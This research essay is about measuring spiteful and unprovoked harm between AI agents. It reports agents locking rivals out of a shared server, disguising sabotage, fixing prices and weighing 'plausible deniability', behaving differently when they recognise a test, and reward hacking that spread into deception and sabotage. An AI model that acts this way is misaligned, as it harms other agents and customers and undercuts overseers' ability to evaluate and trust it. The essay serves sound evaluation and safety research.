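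Identical copies may also agree more easily than agents from different companies, because they are likely to notice the same solution and accept the same arguments. But similarity can also hurt them. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply lowered everyone's reward. The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would behave with a different model.

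### What a lockout takes from the other agents

The harm formulas are hard to apply to the shared codebase because the agents had no numerical score. Suppose a finished rewrite is worth 1 to the agent that completes it and 0 to the others, and each agent has a one-third chance of finishing if none is locked out. An agent that locks out both rivals and is then certain to succeed gains two thirds. The rivals together lose two thirds, so H is 0.67 and, ignoring the few commands the lockout takes, c is −0.67.

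The result changes if no agent would have finished. One Mythos Preview agent weighed the risk that endless rewriting would make the program unusable against locking out the others, which it considered very aggressive. If the conflict would have continued forever, every agent's chance of success was already zero, so the lockout does no harm under the formula, even though two agents lose access. Researchers who measure harm only by lost reward would miss this loss, just as background return does not reflect the removal of idle bots in Territory. They could solve this by counting lost access separately.

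Whether a victim can retaliate depends on the kind of sabotage. An agent whose program has been stopped can restart it and attack the culprit's program in return, which is how these conflicts escalated. An agent locked out of its account can do neither, just as a player removed in Territory cannot respond, so p is close to zero for whichever agent locks the other out first. Every agent therefore has a reason to strike early if it expects the others to do the same.

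Detectability was lower than it would be in an ordinary office because some agents disguised their actions. A victim in a group of three has two suspects, so a random guess would be right half the time. If victims named the right culprit in 80 percent of cases, D would be 0.6. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for D, but researchers could calculate one from the agents' written reasoning and the server's records.

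An agent with full control of the server could damage the others' work on almost every step. If each step counted as an opportunity, the uptake rate would be tiny even if sabotage occurred in every episode. As with the orange mushrooms, it makes more sense to group the steps, counting each discovery of a conflict as one opportunity and recording what the agent did next.

### Harm without a dispute

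Agents can also get in each other's way without knowing they are in conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed lists of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a turn about 30 times per second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

Each extra request took an agent almost no effort and made it slightly harder for everyone else to get through. With so much traffic, a victim would have trouble deciding whom to blame, and the obvious response was to send more requests. This comes closer than the lockouts do to harm that is easy to inflict and can't be punished, although the agents were trying to get their own jobs done. Each request probably did very little damage, so a minimum threshold for harm could exclude every request even though the total effect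 was severe. Researchers should therefore also measure harm over a whole policy, such as running the program for an hour.

### Where harm served a goal

Almost all the harm in these experiments helped the agent that caused it, or at least the agent had reason to think it would:

| Act | Who loses | Effect on the actor before anyone reacts | Can the victim identify the actor? | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
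| Break a price truce | Rival agents | Gains customers | Yes, though perhaps after a delay | Match the price or start a price war |
| Refuse a refund | A simulated customer | Keeps the money | Yes | None that had any effect |
| Shut down another agent's program | That agent | Clears the way for its own version | Not always, because of disguises | Restart it and retaliate |
| Remove another agent's access | That agent | Takes control of the server | Not always | None, unless someone restores access |
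| Flood a job queue | Every other agent | May get more jobs through | Probably not | Send more requests |

The agents fought over the codebase partly for gain and partly because they misread each other. They mistook the effects of conflicting instructions for deliberate obstruction, so some of the sabotage was retaliation for an attack nobody had intended. Anthropic blames the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Telling the agents at the start that each had a different assignment would show how much of the sabotage came from this mistake rather than the assignments themselves.

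The episodes that ended in passivity are the most useful evidence about spite. An agent that had given up on its own rewrite no longer gained anything by damaging the winner's, and it stopped, though it could have continued if it still had access. The agents that removed their harmful code after a truce also undid damage that a spiteful agent would have left in place. Neither case is conclusive, because the winner might have retaliated and a truce gives both sides a reason to behave well.

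Vending-Bench offers a similar test near the end of the year, when an agent could ruin a rival's last few days of sales and leave it little time to respond. If the agent did this at a loss to itself, greed would be a poor explanation. But the models knew they were in a simulation, which may have affected how they treated their rivals throughout.

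## Building a test in which harm is cheap and unseen

In Vending-Bench and the shared codebase, harming others was often useful, so the agents' motives remain unclear. A dedicated test can ensure that an agent gains nothing by causing harm. Economists have run such tests on people since the late 1990s with money-burning games, in which a player can pay to destroy another player's earnings and gets nothing in return.

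### People who pay to destroy money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people into groups of four and let them gamble for money. Two players in each group also received a large gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone then saw the totals and could anonymously destroy other players' money. Destroying £1 cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, so the harm ratio ranged from 50 down to 4.

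Most players (62.5 percent) burned someone's money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. People were about as likely to burn at the highest price as at the lowest, but they burned less. The richest players lost the most, and players without a gift mainly burned gift money, so a sense of unfairness probably explains much of the burning. Everybody chose at the same time, and one player who expected to lose their gift wrote, "I fried them first", so fear may explain some of the burning too.

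Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* removed the fear by carrying out the decisions of only one player, picked at random afterwards, so anyone whose choice counted was safe from the others. Almost half the players still burned money, destroying about 23 percent of the others' earnings. This was no less per person than in the earlier experiment, where the figure was 48.7 percent but three people could burn each victim, which works out at about 16 percent each.

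Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, also removed the unfairness. Forty students worked in fixed pairs, earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and after each round could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. In the open version, the partner learned exactly what had happened. In the hidden version, the partner also lost a random amount of up to €1.60 and saw only the total loss. The students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of open decisions and 39.4 percent of hidden ones.

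The harm was not always hidden, because a partner who lost more than €1.60 knew that the other student was partly responsible. The random loss was one of 17 equally likely amounts. If the partner had earned enough to cover both the random and the deliberate loss, destroying 80 cents exposed the other student 47 percent of the time, and destroying 10 cents did so 6 percent of the time.

Students in the open version could also take revenge in the next round, so the difference between the versions reflects both being seen and possible retaliation. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann, separates the two effects by having people play only once. Players had to pay a fifth of the value of any money they destroyed. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of this research by Jeon and Mago (2026), 10 percent of players destroyed money in the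 open version, compared with 25.8 percent when chance might have destroyed it anyway. Being seen therefore seems to hold people back even when there is no later round for revenge.

Among the players who destroyed money, 56 percent in the hidden version and 86 percent in the open one expected the other person to do the same to them at the same moment. That leaves about 11 percent of all players in the hidden version, and 1.4 percent in the open one, who destroyed money without expecting to lose any. These are better estimates of spite, though some people may have claimed to expect an attack to excuse their own.

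Jeon and Mago report destruction rates of zero, 4, 11 and 15.5 percent from four experiments in which only one of the two players could destroy anything. In the experiment with the zero rate, the rate was 77.8 percent when both players could strike, so a test that lets both sides attack may mostly measure fear of being attacked.

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would harm other people, and language models were only a tool that some of the victims had used. They paid people to count emojis in pictures and let some of them look up a model's answers. Another 491 people then decided whether to spend their own tokens to destroy the counters' bonuses, with each token spent destroying five. On average, they destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of someone who had used the model for every task, and about 10 percent of the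 bonus of someone who had no access to it.

The burners started with more money in total than their victims (£2.65 compared with £2.00), so they were not destroying money to catch up with richer people. But they may have compared only the bonuses, and the victims' bonuses were larger. Destruction rose steadily with use of the model, which suggests that people were punishing what they saw as unearned money. The 10 percent figure is closer to a rate of unprovoked harm, and at least half of the participants destroyed nothing in that case.

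### Language models in punishment games

Close equivalents of the money-burning game for language models let a player remove another's points after seeing how that player behaved. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), by Li and Shirado, includes a prompt in which a model gives 50 points to a partner that gives nothing back. The model can then give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 of the partner's, the same five-to-one ratio that Abbink and Herrmann used. A model that removes the points may be punishing selfishness. Without the giving stage, the prompt would be a money-burning game.

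*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Four copies of a model play ten rounds together. In each round, every player gets 20 tokens and can put some into a shared pot, which pays each player 0.4 tokens for every token in it. Players can then spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player, and are told in the prompt that the victim will not know who did it. The harm ratio of 3 just meets the threshold used for Melting Pot.

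| Model size (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment per token the target contributed | The same, first round only | Correlation between punishment received and punishment given in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

A positive figure for extra punishment means that players punished the most generous contributors hardest. Three of the mid-sized models did this over the whole game, while the largest model tended to punish players that contributed little. Teo warns that the pattern is unstable, and the 7-billion-parameter model's figure changes sign between the first round and the full game. The punishment stage slightly lowered final contributions at every model size, whereas in comparable experiments with people it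 raised them by about 12 tokens.

The models' punishment of generous players may have simpler explanations than spite. The published punishment prompt lists each player's contribution to the pot but doesn't explain what the pot does. A small model could produce the same pattern by copying the larger numbers into its answer. The prompt also leaves out any punishment the model received earlier, so the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that these models don't retaliate. Teo's program recorded zero punishment when it couldn't read a reply, which understates how much the models punished and pulls the targeting figures toward zero.

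*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) had four different models play a similar game. Letting the players communicate raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Contributions increase the group's total in this game, so punishment probably caused the loss. Madmoun and Lahlou think players that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. A researcher who measured only contributions would have concluded that communication made the groups better off.

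### Designing the test

A money-burning game for a language model can be very small. The tested agent and another agent each have 100 points, and the tested agent chooses one of these options:

- leave everything as it is
- pay c points to remove 30 points from the other agent
- pay c points to remove 30 points from a pot that belongs to nobody

Emptying the pot has the same effect on the agent's score as harming the other agent, but it hurts nobody. How often the agent empties it therefore shows how often it removes points out of confusion, curiosity or a wish to do something. Jeon and Mago report that people destroyed significantly less when they had something else to do, so boredom may explain some of the destruction in these games. Abbink and Sadrieh placed the choice inside the advertisement task partly for this reason. A model's choice should likewise be a small part of a longer job.

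In the basic version, only the tested agent can act, so it has no reason to strike first out of fear. All agents start with equal scores, so it also has little reason for envy. The instructions say that only its own points count and that nobody will rank the agents.

The first variable is c, the cost of harming another agent. Setting it to 0, 6 or 30 points makes the harm ratio infinite, 5 or 1. A separate condition measures harm for gain by paying the agent 6 points to harm. Jeon and Mago report that people destroy slightly less when real money is at stake but respond to prices in much the same way. Points may mean little to a model, so it would help to let the agent spend them on something useful for its job, such as extra attempts at a task.

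The test should also vary whether the other agent can tell who harmed it, without changing the damage. In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, chance might have destroyed the money anyway, so the player's act did less harm on average than in the open version. A better design would have chance remove some of the other agent's points in every condition, in addition to anything the tested agent removes. The researcher then varies only whether the other agent afterwards reads a full account naming the culprit or just its own final score. The chance losses need to vary widely, or a large loss will expose the culprit.

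The test needs a separate setting for retaliation, which controls whether the other agent can remove 30 points from the tested agent afterwards, regardless of whether it knows who harmed it. The refused refunds in Vending-Bench show that a victim can know who harmed it and still be unable to retaliate. If an agent does less harm when the victim can see it but can't retaliate, something other than fear of retaliation is restraining it.

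In a further condition, the other agent provokes the tested agent by removing 30 of its points before the choice. For comparison, the tested agent instead loses the points by chance or to a different agent. The researcher can then see whether the tested agent retaliates against the agent that took its points or just becomes more destructive after any loss.

The test should run every condition with both neutral and loaded wording. Zizzo and Oswald's instructions used the word "eliminate" and never mentioned burning. A loaded version might call the same act sabotage, or tell the agent it is a ruthless trader. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, significantly changed how models divided money. It recommends testing many neutral variations. Teo tried four names for the same punishment and found no consistent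 effect, but the published comparison shows how much the models contributed under each name, not how much they punished.

The last part of the design is a comprehension check, in which a separate copy of the agent reads the instructions and works out both agents' scores after each choice. The main copy shouldn't take the check, because the questions might reveal what the test is about. Zizzo and Oswald found that leaving out the people who seemed confused barely changed the share who burned. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, the average participant answered only 75 percent of the comprehension questions correctly. An agent that harms others by mistake still harms them, so researchers should report results both with and without the agents that fail the check.

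The test combines three costs, two levels of visibility, two retaliation settings, provocation or none, and two kinds of wording, which makes 48 combinations. The condition that rewards harm and the extra comparisons for provocation add a few more.

### Telling the motives apart

Jeon and Mago write a player's motives as a sum. In a simplified form, a player destroys another's money when

α + βδ + r + s > c.

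δ is the amount destroyed and c is the cost to the player. The player gets α from the act itself and β from each unit of damage. The term r is the wish to retaliate for harm the other player has done or seems likely to do, and s is the value the player puts on the change in their relative payoffs. Changing the damage while keeping the cost fixed helps measure β, and adding provocation helps measure r. The ownerless pot shows how much the player likes destroying things when there is no victim.

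The table shows what each explanation predicts, with invented percentages:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Spite | The agent pays to harm an unprovoking stranger in 20 percent of trials but pays to empty the pot in only 1 percent |
| Gain | It harms when only harm pays, chooses evenly between harm and the pot when both pay the same, and stops when harm costs points |
| Retaliation | Harm rises from 1 percent to 60 percent after the other agent takes points, but stays near 1 percent after a chance loss |
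| Error | It removes points from the other agent and from the pot equally often, and more often when it fails the comprehension check |
| Role-play | Harm is 1 percent in neutral wording and 50 percent when the prompt calls the agent ruthless, whatever the cost |

An agent could have several of these motives. A spiteful agent might also fear retaliation, and then its spite would appear mainly in the hidden conditions. Suppose it harms the other agent in 2 percent of trials when the other agent can see and respond, and in 20 percent when the other agent can do neither. Random error would not explain that difference well, because the agent seems to be considering the consequences.

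Wanting to finish ahead is harder to separate from spite. Removing 30 points from an equal opponent puts the tested agent in front, and it may care about this even after reading that nobody will rank the agents. Starting the other agent with only 40 points would help, because the tested agent would already be far ahead. If it still gives up its own points to remove the other's, wanting to win is a less convincing explanation, though the agent might still want a bigger lead.

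Retaliation in a game with only one choice can't deter anything, so an agent that gives up 6 points to retaliate gains nothing. This looks like the vengefulness that Macé and colleagues count as spite, but the agent may just be following a rule about fairness that it learned from human writing. To test this, the researcher could tell the agent that the other agent took the points by accident. If it still retaliates as often, a rule about fairness explains its behaviour less well.

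The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. Madmoun and Lahlou classed 83 percent of the written reasoning as generic or role-play among models that had first played simpler games and received only vague advice between games. Much of it resembled a textbook answer and had little to do with what the other players had done.

### How many trials the test needs

Suppose an agent does no harm in 300 independent trials. An agent with a true harm rate of 1 percent would have a 4.9 percent chance (0.99^300) of producing the same result. At 95 percent confidence, the trials therefore rule out harm rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. An agent with a 1 percent rate that faced 100,000 such choices a day would do harm about 1,000 times a day.

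Repeated samples of one prompt are not independent. A model may treat one story as a threat and do harm in nearly every sample, but find a slightly different story harmless. If a researcher takes m samples from each prompt, and samples from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then N samples are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The people in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment each made 13 decisions, with a correlation of 0.61. By this formula, their 6,383 decisions were worth about 770 independent ones, or 1.6 per person.

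If the same correlation held between a model's answers to one prompt, 300 samples without any harm would mean very different things:

| How the researcher collected the 300 samples | Equivalent independent trials | Highest harm rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, once each | 300 | 1% |
| 30 prompts, 10 times each | 46 | 6% |
| One prompt, 300 times | 1.6 | 84% |

Running one prompt 300 times gives a good estimate for that prompt but very little information about how the agent would respond to others. The true correlation for a model could be higher or lower than 0.61, and it can't be estimated from the data if no harm occurs. Counting prompts instead of samples is safer, and raises the limit for 30 prompts to 9.5 percent. Even 300 prompts may be too similar if they differ only by a few words.

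Comparing conditions takes many more trials when harm is rare. Abbink and Herrmann found harm rates of 10 and 25.8 percent in the conditions they compared. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, a researcher needs about 90 independent trials per condition. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent with the same probability takes about 2,300 per condition. Researchers should also choose their main comparisons in advance, because two or three out of 48 would look significant by chance.

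Unreadable replies and refusals need their own categories. If 30 of 300 replies are unreadable and the rest are harmless, the share of harmful choices could be from 0 to 10 percent. Counting the unreadable replies as harmless, as Teo's program did, would hide this uncertainty.

### The case against toy games

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that simple games with current language models can't give robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Results from simple games are hard to apply to complex situations, but in complex games researchers struggle to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability. Models also respond strongly to framing, and they have probably read about the classic games during training. An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate only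 because it fails to see what it could gain by defecting, which would falsely reassure researchers.

The design above varies the wording to measure the effect of framing, and its comprehension check catches some incompetence. Incompetence is also a weaker objection for recent models, since agents that organise cartels and lock rivals out of a server can clearly pursue a goal. But the design can't show that a model which leaves a stranger's 30 points alone would also leave a rival's work alone when the two are competing for control of the same program.

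Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents, each with many different tasks, and studying how each affects the results when agents interact. One property is "positional preferences", which includes spite and a preference for ending up better off than others. Tilli also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do. Current models' tendencies probably come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so they may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. The same limit applies to any money-burning experiment, however many trials it includes.

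Tilli still thinks simulations are useful for checking predictions. Suppose an agent in small tests takes 20 percent of unseen opportunities for harm and 2 percent of visible ones. If it then meets 30 unseen and 50 visible opportunities in Externality Mushrooms, it should do harm about seven times. A result close to seven would be some evidence that the small tests had measured a lasting tendency. If the agent did harm 40 times, the tests must have missed something important, such as how it behaves when food is scarce. Tilli acknowledges that the proposal carries a similar risk, because researchers may leave out or misdefine a property that turns out to matter.

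### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it realises it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Tilli cites five studies of it from 2024 and 2025, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham and colleagues. Tilli considers the risk especially serious in simulations that differ a lot from the work models actually do. A game about removing a stranger's points is one example. The studies tested older models, so they can't show how often the models of late 2026 recognise a test.

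It is hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects that its environment isn't real. It may behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test, but worse if it decides it is playing a game, because nobody real gets hurt. In Masumori and Ikegami's small experiment, however, GPT-4o attacked less often after reading that it was playing in a simulation game.

Being watched affects people too. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in rural Namibia in which 29.8 percent of people destroyed money when other participants could not identify them, compared with 15.8 percent when they had to tell the experimenter in person. The rate was 19.4 percent when the experimenter could not identify them either, so more privacy did not always lead to more destruction.

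Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for a test of unseen harm. Researchers can truthfully tell a model that the other agent won't find out, but a model that suspects a test will also suspect that researchers are reading its answers. Suppose a model recognises the test in 80 percent of trials and never does harm in those, but does harm in 5 percent of the rest. The measured harm rate would then be 1 percent, a fifth of the rate when the model believes the situation is real.

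Researchers can partly allow for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by looking for mentions of a test in its reasoning, or by asking a separate copy how likely the situation is to be a test. If an agent did no harm in 300 independent trials but showed signs of suspicion in 240, only the other 60 would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The highest plausible harm rate would rise from 1 percent to 4.9 percent. Even this may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

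A test can also offer the same choice in a more ordinary setting, such as a programming job. An agent that runs short of disk space could free the same amount by deleting either unowned leftover files or another agent's only backups. An agent that wants only the space has no reason to prefer the backups.

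## Changing scoring, visibility and training in response

A designer who finds a high opportunity rate can change how the environment scores agents, let others see who did harm, add a referee, or remove the harmful action. Scoring comes first because it can make harm benefit the agent that does it without any change to the game.

### The orange mushroom under relative scoring

Suppose a designer scores each player in Externality Mushrooms by its own return minus the average return of the other four. As before, the map has 16 red mushrooms, and a player that eats an orange one instead of standing still loses 0.9 points. The other players lose 0.8 points each, so the eater's score drops by only 0.1. If the eater would have eaten no red mushrooms anyway, it loses 0.1 points and the others lose 1 point each, so its score rises by 0.9.

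| How the designer scores the eater | Change if it would have eaten an equal share of the red mushrooms | Change if it would have eaten none |
|---|---|---|
| Own return | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Own return minus the others' average | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Own return plus a tenth of the others' total | −1.22 | −0.5 |

Under relative scoring, an average forager loses 0.1 points by eating an orange mushroom, however many red mushrooms there are, because everyone loses the same amount of food and those losses cancel out. With 16 red mushrooms on the map, eating the orange one raises the relative score of any player that would have eaten less than 18 percent of the red ones. An equal share is 20 percent, so a player needs to be only slightly worse than average at foraging to gain from sabotage. In the SocialJax version, the orange mushroom takes 0.2 points from everyone, so this harm does not lower the eater's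 relative score.

Relative scoring also removes a reason to help. A green mushroom gives all five players 0.4 points, so eating one doesn't change the eater's relative score.

Macé and colleagues suggest the opposite change, giving agents some reward for benefiting others, as in the last row of the table. With even a tiny reward of this kind, harm that would otherwise not affect an agent's own score lowers it. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, since the Melting Pot agents trained on their group's average return still failed to cooperate in Coins.

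### Ranking agents against rivals they never meet

Tournament organisers rarely subtract averages, but ranking has a similar effect. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to lower their opponent's score by 100 points without changing their own and without the opponent noticing. A player that wants only points has no reason to do this, but one that wants a high rank always does. It would even give up a few of its own points for the chance, because the opponent may then fall below it in the final standings.

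Paying entrants in proportion to their points would avoid the problem, but Oesterheld considers this impractical, partly because it would pay people just for entering. The proposed remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Everyone in Group A plays everyone in Group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. Entrants then don't compete for rank with the opponents they play, so an opponent's loss doesn't in itself benefit them.

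Matching each strategy only against members of the other group would make the ranking less accurate. With 40 entrants split into two groups of 20, each strategy would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld gives the figure as 19, but the other group has 20 members.) If opponents vary a lot, the uncertainty in each strategy's average score would grow by about 40 percent.

Two groups are enough only for two-player games. In a five-player game like Externality Mushrooms, some entrants would share a map with rivals from their own group. Organisers could instead use five groups and take one player from each, or have each entrant play with four fixed bots.

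The 2023 Melting Pot contest used bots in this way, and entrants still did well in ways that left the bots worse off. Separating the rankings removes the incentive for spite, but agents can still gain by harming others.

The separation can also fail after the tournament. If organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run an ordinary tournament with them and announce a different winner. If they publish the scores, readers may compare the two groups. Entrants who care about these unofficial rankings have a reason to be spiteful again. Oesterheld considers publishing ranks without scores, but then nobody could tell whether second place was close to first, and risky strategies might become more attractive.

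How much this matters depends on the game and the number of entrants. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive to harm opponents was weak in past Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offered no way to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself. The incentive also weakens as a tournament grows, since a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But a strategy that harms everyone it meets will also harm its close rivals. If only two entrants have a real chance of winning and can recognise each other, each point one takes from the other improves its standing against its only serious rival by a full point.

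Selecting agents by rank during training creates the same problem, so Macé and colleagues recommend selecting on absolute performance instead. A developer could also split competing copies of an agent into two groups and keep the best copy from each, as long as nobody later compares the two winners and discards one.

Changing the score isn't enough if the instructions still present the task as a competition. According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's tests for Anthropic, the Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview described the agents as competitors and included a threat to shut down those that earned too little. An agent that believed this had a reason to want its rivals to fail, even if its official score was only its own bank balance.

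Competition between teams can make teammates cooperate more. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Stringhi, Gil-Gallen and Albertazzi had pairs of people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When a pair competed against another pair, cooperation within it rose by 16 percentage points, although winning brought no money. Ranking teams might therefore protect teammates from each other, but it would give each team a reason to sabotage the other, as the scoring in PillagerBench does.

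### Letting others see who did it

In Externality Mushrooms, a designer could show who ate an orange mushroom by temporarily changing that player's colour. The eater would still lose nothing unless another player responded, and responding by eating another orange mushroom would also hurt innocent players.

A beam that fined its target 2 points would let the other agents punish only the culprit. They would have to hit the culprit at least 45 percent of the time to cancel the 0.9-point gain from the table. Each agent might leave the shooting to others, because the shooter gives up foraging time and everybody shares the benefit.

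The best evidence that visibility restrains harm comes from the money-burning games, in which people destroyed less when others could see it. There is much less evidence from AI agents. Andon Labs found that when Claude Fable 5 was thinking about proposing a price agreement in the Arena, its reasoning mentioned "plausible deniability" and that the worst outcome was being ignored. That suggests the model considered the chance of being caught, but not that it would have behaved better if everyone could see its actions.

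The visibility that exposes sabotage also helps agents enforce agreements that harm outsiders. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 agreeing on prices with its rivals, then frequently threatening a price war against any agent that undercut them. It could make that threat because it could see each rival's prices and tell when one was charging customers less than agreed.

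### Adding a referee

A referee can punish harm even when the victims can't see the harm or respond to it. If the referee catches every player that eats an orange mushroom, a fine just above 0.9 points removes the gain under relative scoring. If it checks a random 5 percent of cases, the fine has to exceed 18 points.

Mistakes make a referee much less useful. Suppose it names the right player 60 percent of the time, otherwise blames one of the other four, and fines whoever it names 10 points. The culprit loses 6 points on average, but the innocent players lose 4 between them, as much as they lost to the mushroom. Under relative scoring, the fines on innocent players also give the culprit back 1 of its 6 points.

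A referee can adjust its rewards and fines instead of fixing them in advance. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an outside agent that watches learning agents and gives them extra rewards and punishments to promote cooperation. It chooses these by predicting how each agent's behaviour will change after its next update. This requires access to the training process, or a good model of it, so the method suits a laboratory better than a market where different companies own the agents.

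Opus 4.8's reasoning in Vending-Bench suggests how a language model might respond to a referee. The simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. Before joining one price agreement, the model considered whether anyone would report it. It decided that the rules allowed coordination and joined, raising its main drink prices by about 34 percent. Another time, it rejected a similar deal as risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that when the model refused to misbehave, it seemed to do so because it feared bad consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had more often given ethical reasons.

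An agent that behaves well only to avoid penalties may behave worse once it learns that the referee does nothing. In the July Arena round, management never acted on a complaint. Rerunning the same game with managers who investigate complaints and issue fines would measure the effect of enforcement, and a further round without enforcement would show whether any restraint lasted. The designer would first have to decide what counts as an offence, because punishing agents for breaking price truces would protect cartels.

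### Whether to remove the harmful action

The most direct remedy is to delete the orange mushroom or the beam, which brings the opportunity rate for that action to zero. Macé and colleagues suggest a version of this for training, in which developers replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm, and remove games like Chicken, where a reputation for aggression is an advantage. They make an exception for methods such as debate, in which developers use competition between AI systems to check the systems' answers. For systems that learn from people, they suggest filtering the data and telling demonstrators how to behave toward other agents.

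One objection to removing harmful actions is that an agent can't learn to hold back, or show that it would, if it never gets the chance to do harm. Another is that agents can't deter others without some power to punish. In the 2017 apple game, for example, agents often ran out of food without tagging.

The first objection is weaker for harm that barely lowers an agent's own return and can't be punished than for other kinds. Training on that return does little to discourage such harm, and relative scoring can reward it. Agents learn restraint from opportunities to do harm only if training penalises taking them, so a designer who keeps them for that purpose also needs a referee or a reward for helping. In a test, though, the opportunities with little loss and no punishment are the ones worth keeping, because they show what the agent does when nothing stops it.

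Deterrence is harder to settle. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but acknowledge that researchers still lack a clear way to tell useful punishment from spite. One compromise is to let agents fire only at players the referee has marked for breaking a rule. That would prevent unprovoked attacks but keep the threat of punishment. A separate test would still be needed to find out whether agents would attack without provocation.

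Developers of language models face the same choice when a training task rewards misconduct. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove such environments. In an earlier study, the company found a way to leave them in place. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, which also led it to deceive and sabotage.

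mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on the study, reproduces its remedy. The researchers added one line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, and the misbehaviour spread much less. They think the model had learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways, and that the permission broke this association. mbgsec objects that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt isn't a fix.

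In a game with a harmful action, the equivalent would be to tell agents that the rules permit the action. This might stop the behaviour from spreading to other situations, but it would not protect the victims in the game. The study was about cheating on code, so someone would have to test whether the method works for harm between agents.

### What changed with Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 provides a rare public example of a developer removing training that it blamed for misconduct toward other parties. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

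Andon Labs then compared the two models in Vending-Bench. Anthropic's report gives the final balances at two settings for how much a model reasons before it acts.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, "Max" reasoning | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, "High" reasoning | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Money sent to fraudulent suppliers | Baseline | About 30 times as much |
| Prices accepted from suppliers | About half of Opus 4.8's | Baseline |
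| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |
| Other deceptive or power-seeking conduct | Yes | None found |

In one run, Opus 4.8 paid a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". Anthropic says the model earned less because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. The company says it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging misconduct.

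Anthropic and Andon Labs differ slightly on how well the model behaved. Anthropic reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the kind of concerning behaviour seen in other recent models. Andon Labs found that the model fixed prices and continued after recognising that it was colluding, but found no other misconduct.

The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's explanation but can't prove it, because Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in more than the removed training. Anthropic also removed two kinds of training together, so the results don't show which one encouraged dishonesty or which one protected the model from scams. Anthropic may have had other evidence, since it says it monitors how training environments affect alignment, but its explanation gives no figures.

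Much of the lost income may be unrelated to honesty. Opus 4.8 finished $7,945 behind its predecessor at the Max setting but only $2,184 behind at High, a gap nearly three quarters smaller. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at High and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and suspects that it was forgetting things. Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and often left its machine mostly empty.

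Small samples add to the uncertainty. Andon Labs lists Opus 4.7's Max balance as an average of five runs, plus or minus $1,181. If that margin is a standard error and the other averages are about as uncertain, the gap at Max is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, while the gap at High is only 1.3 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance.

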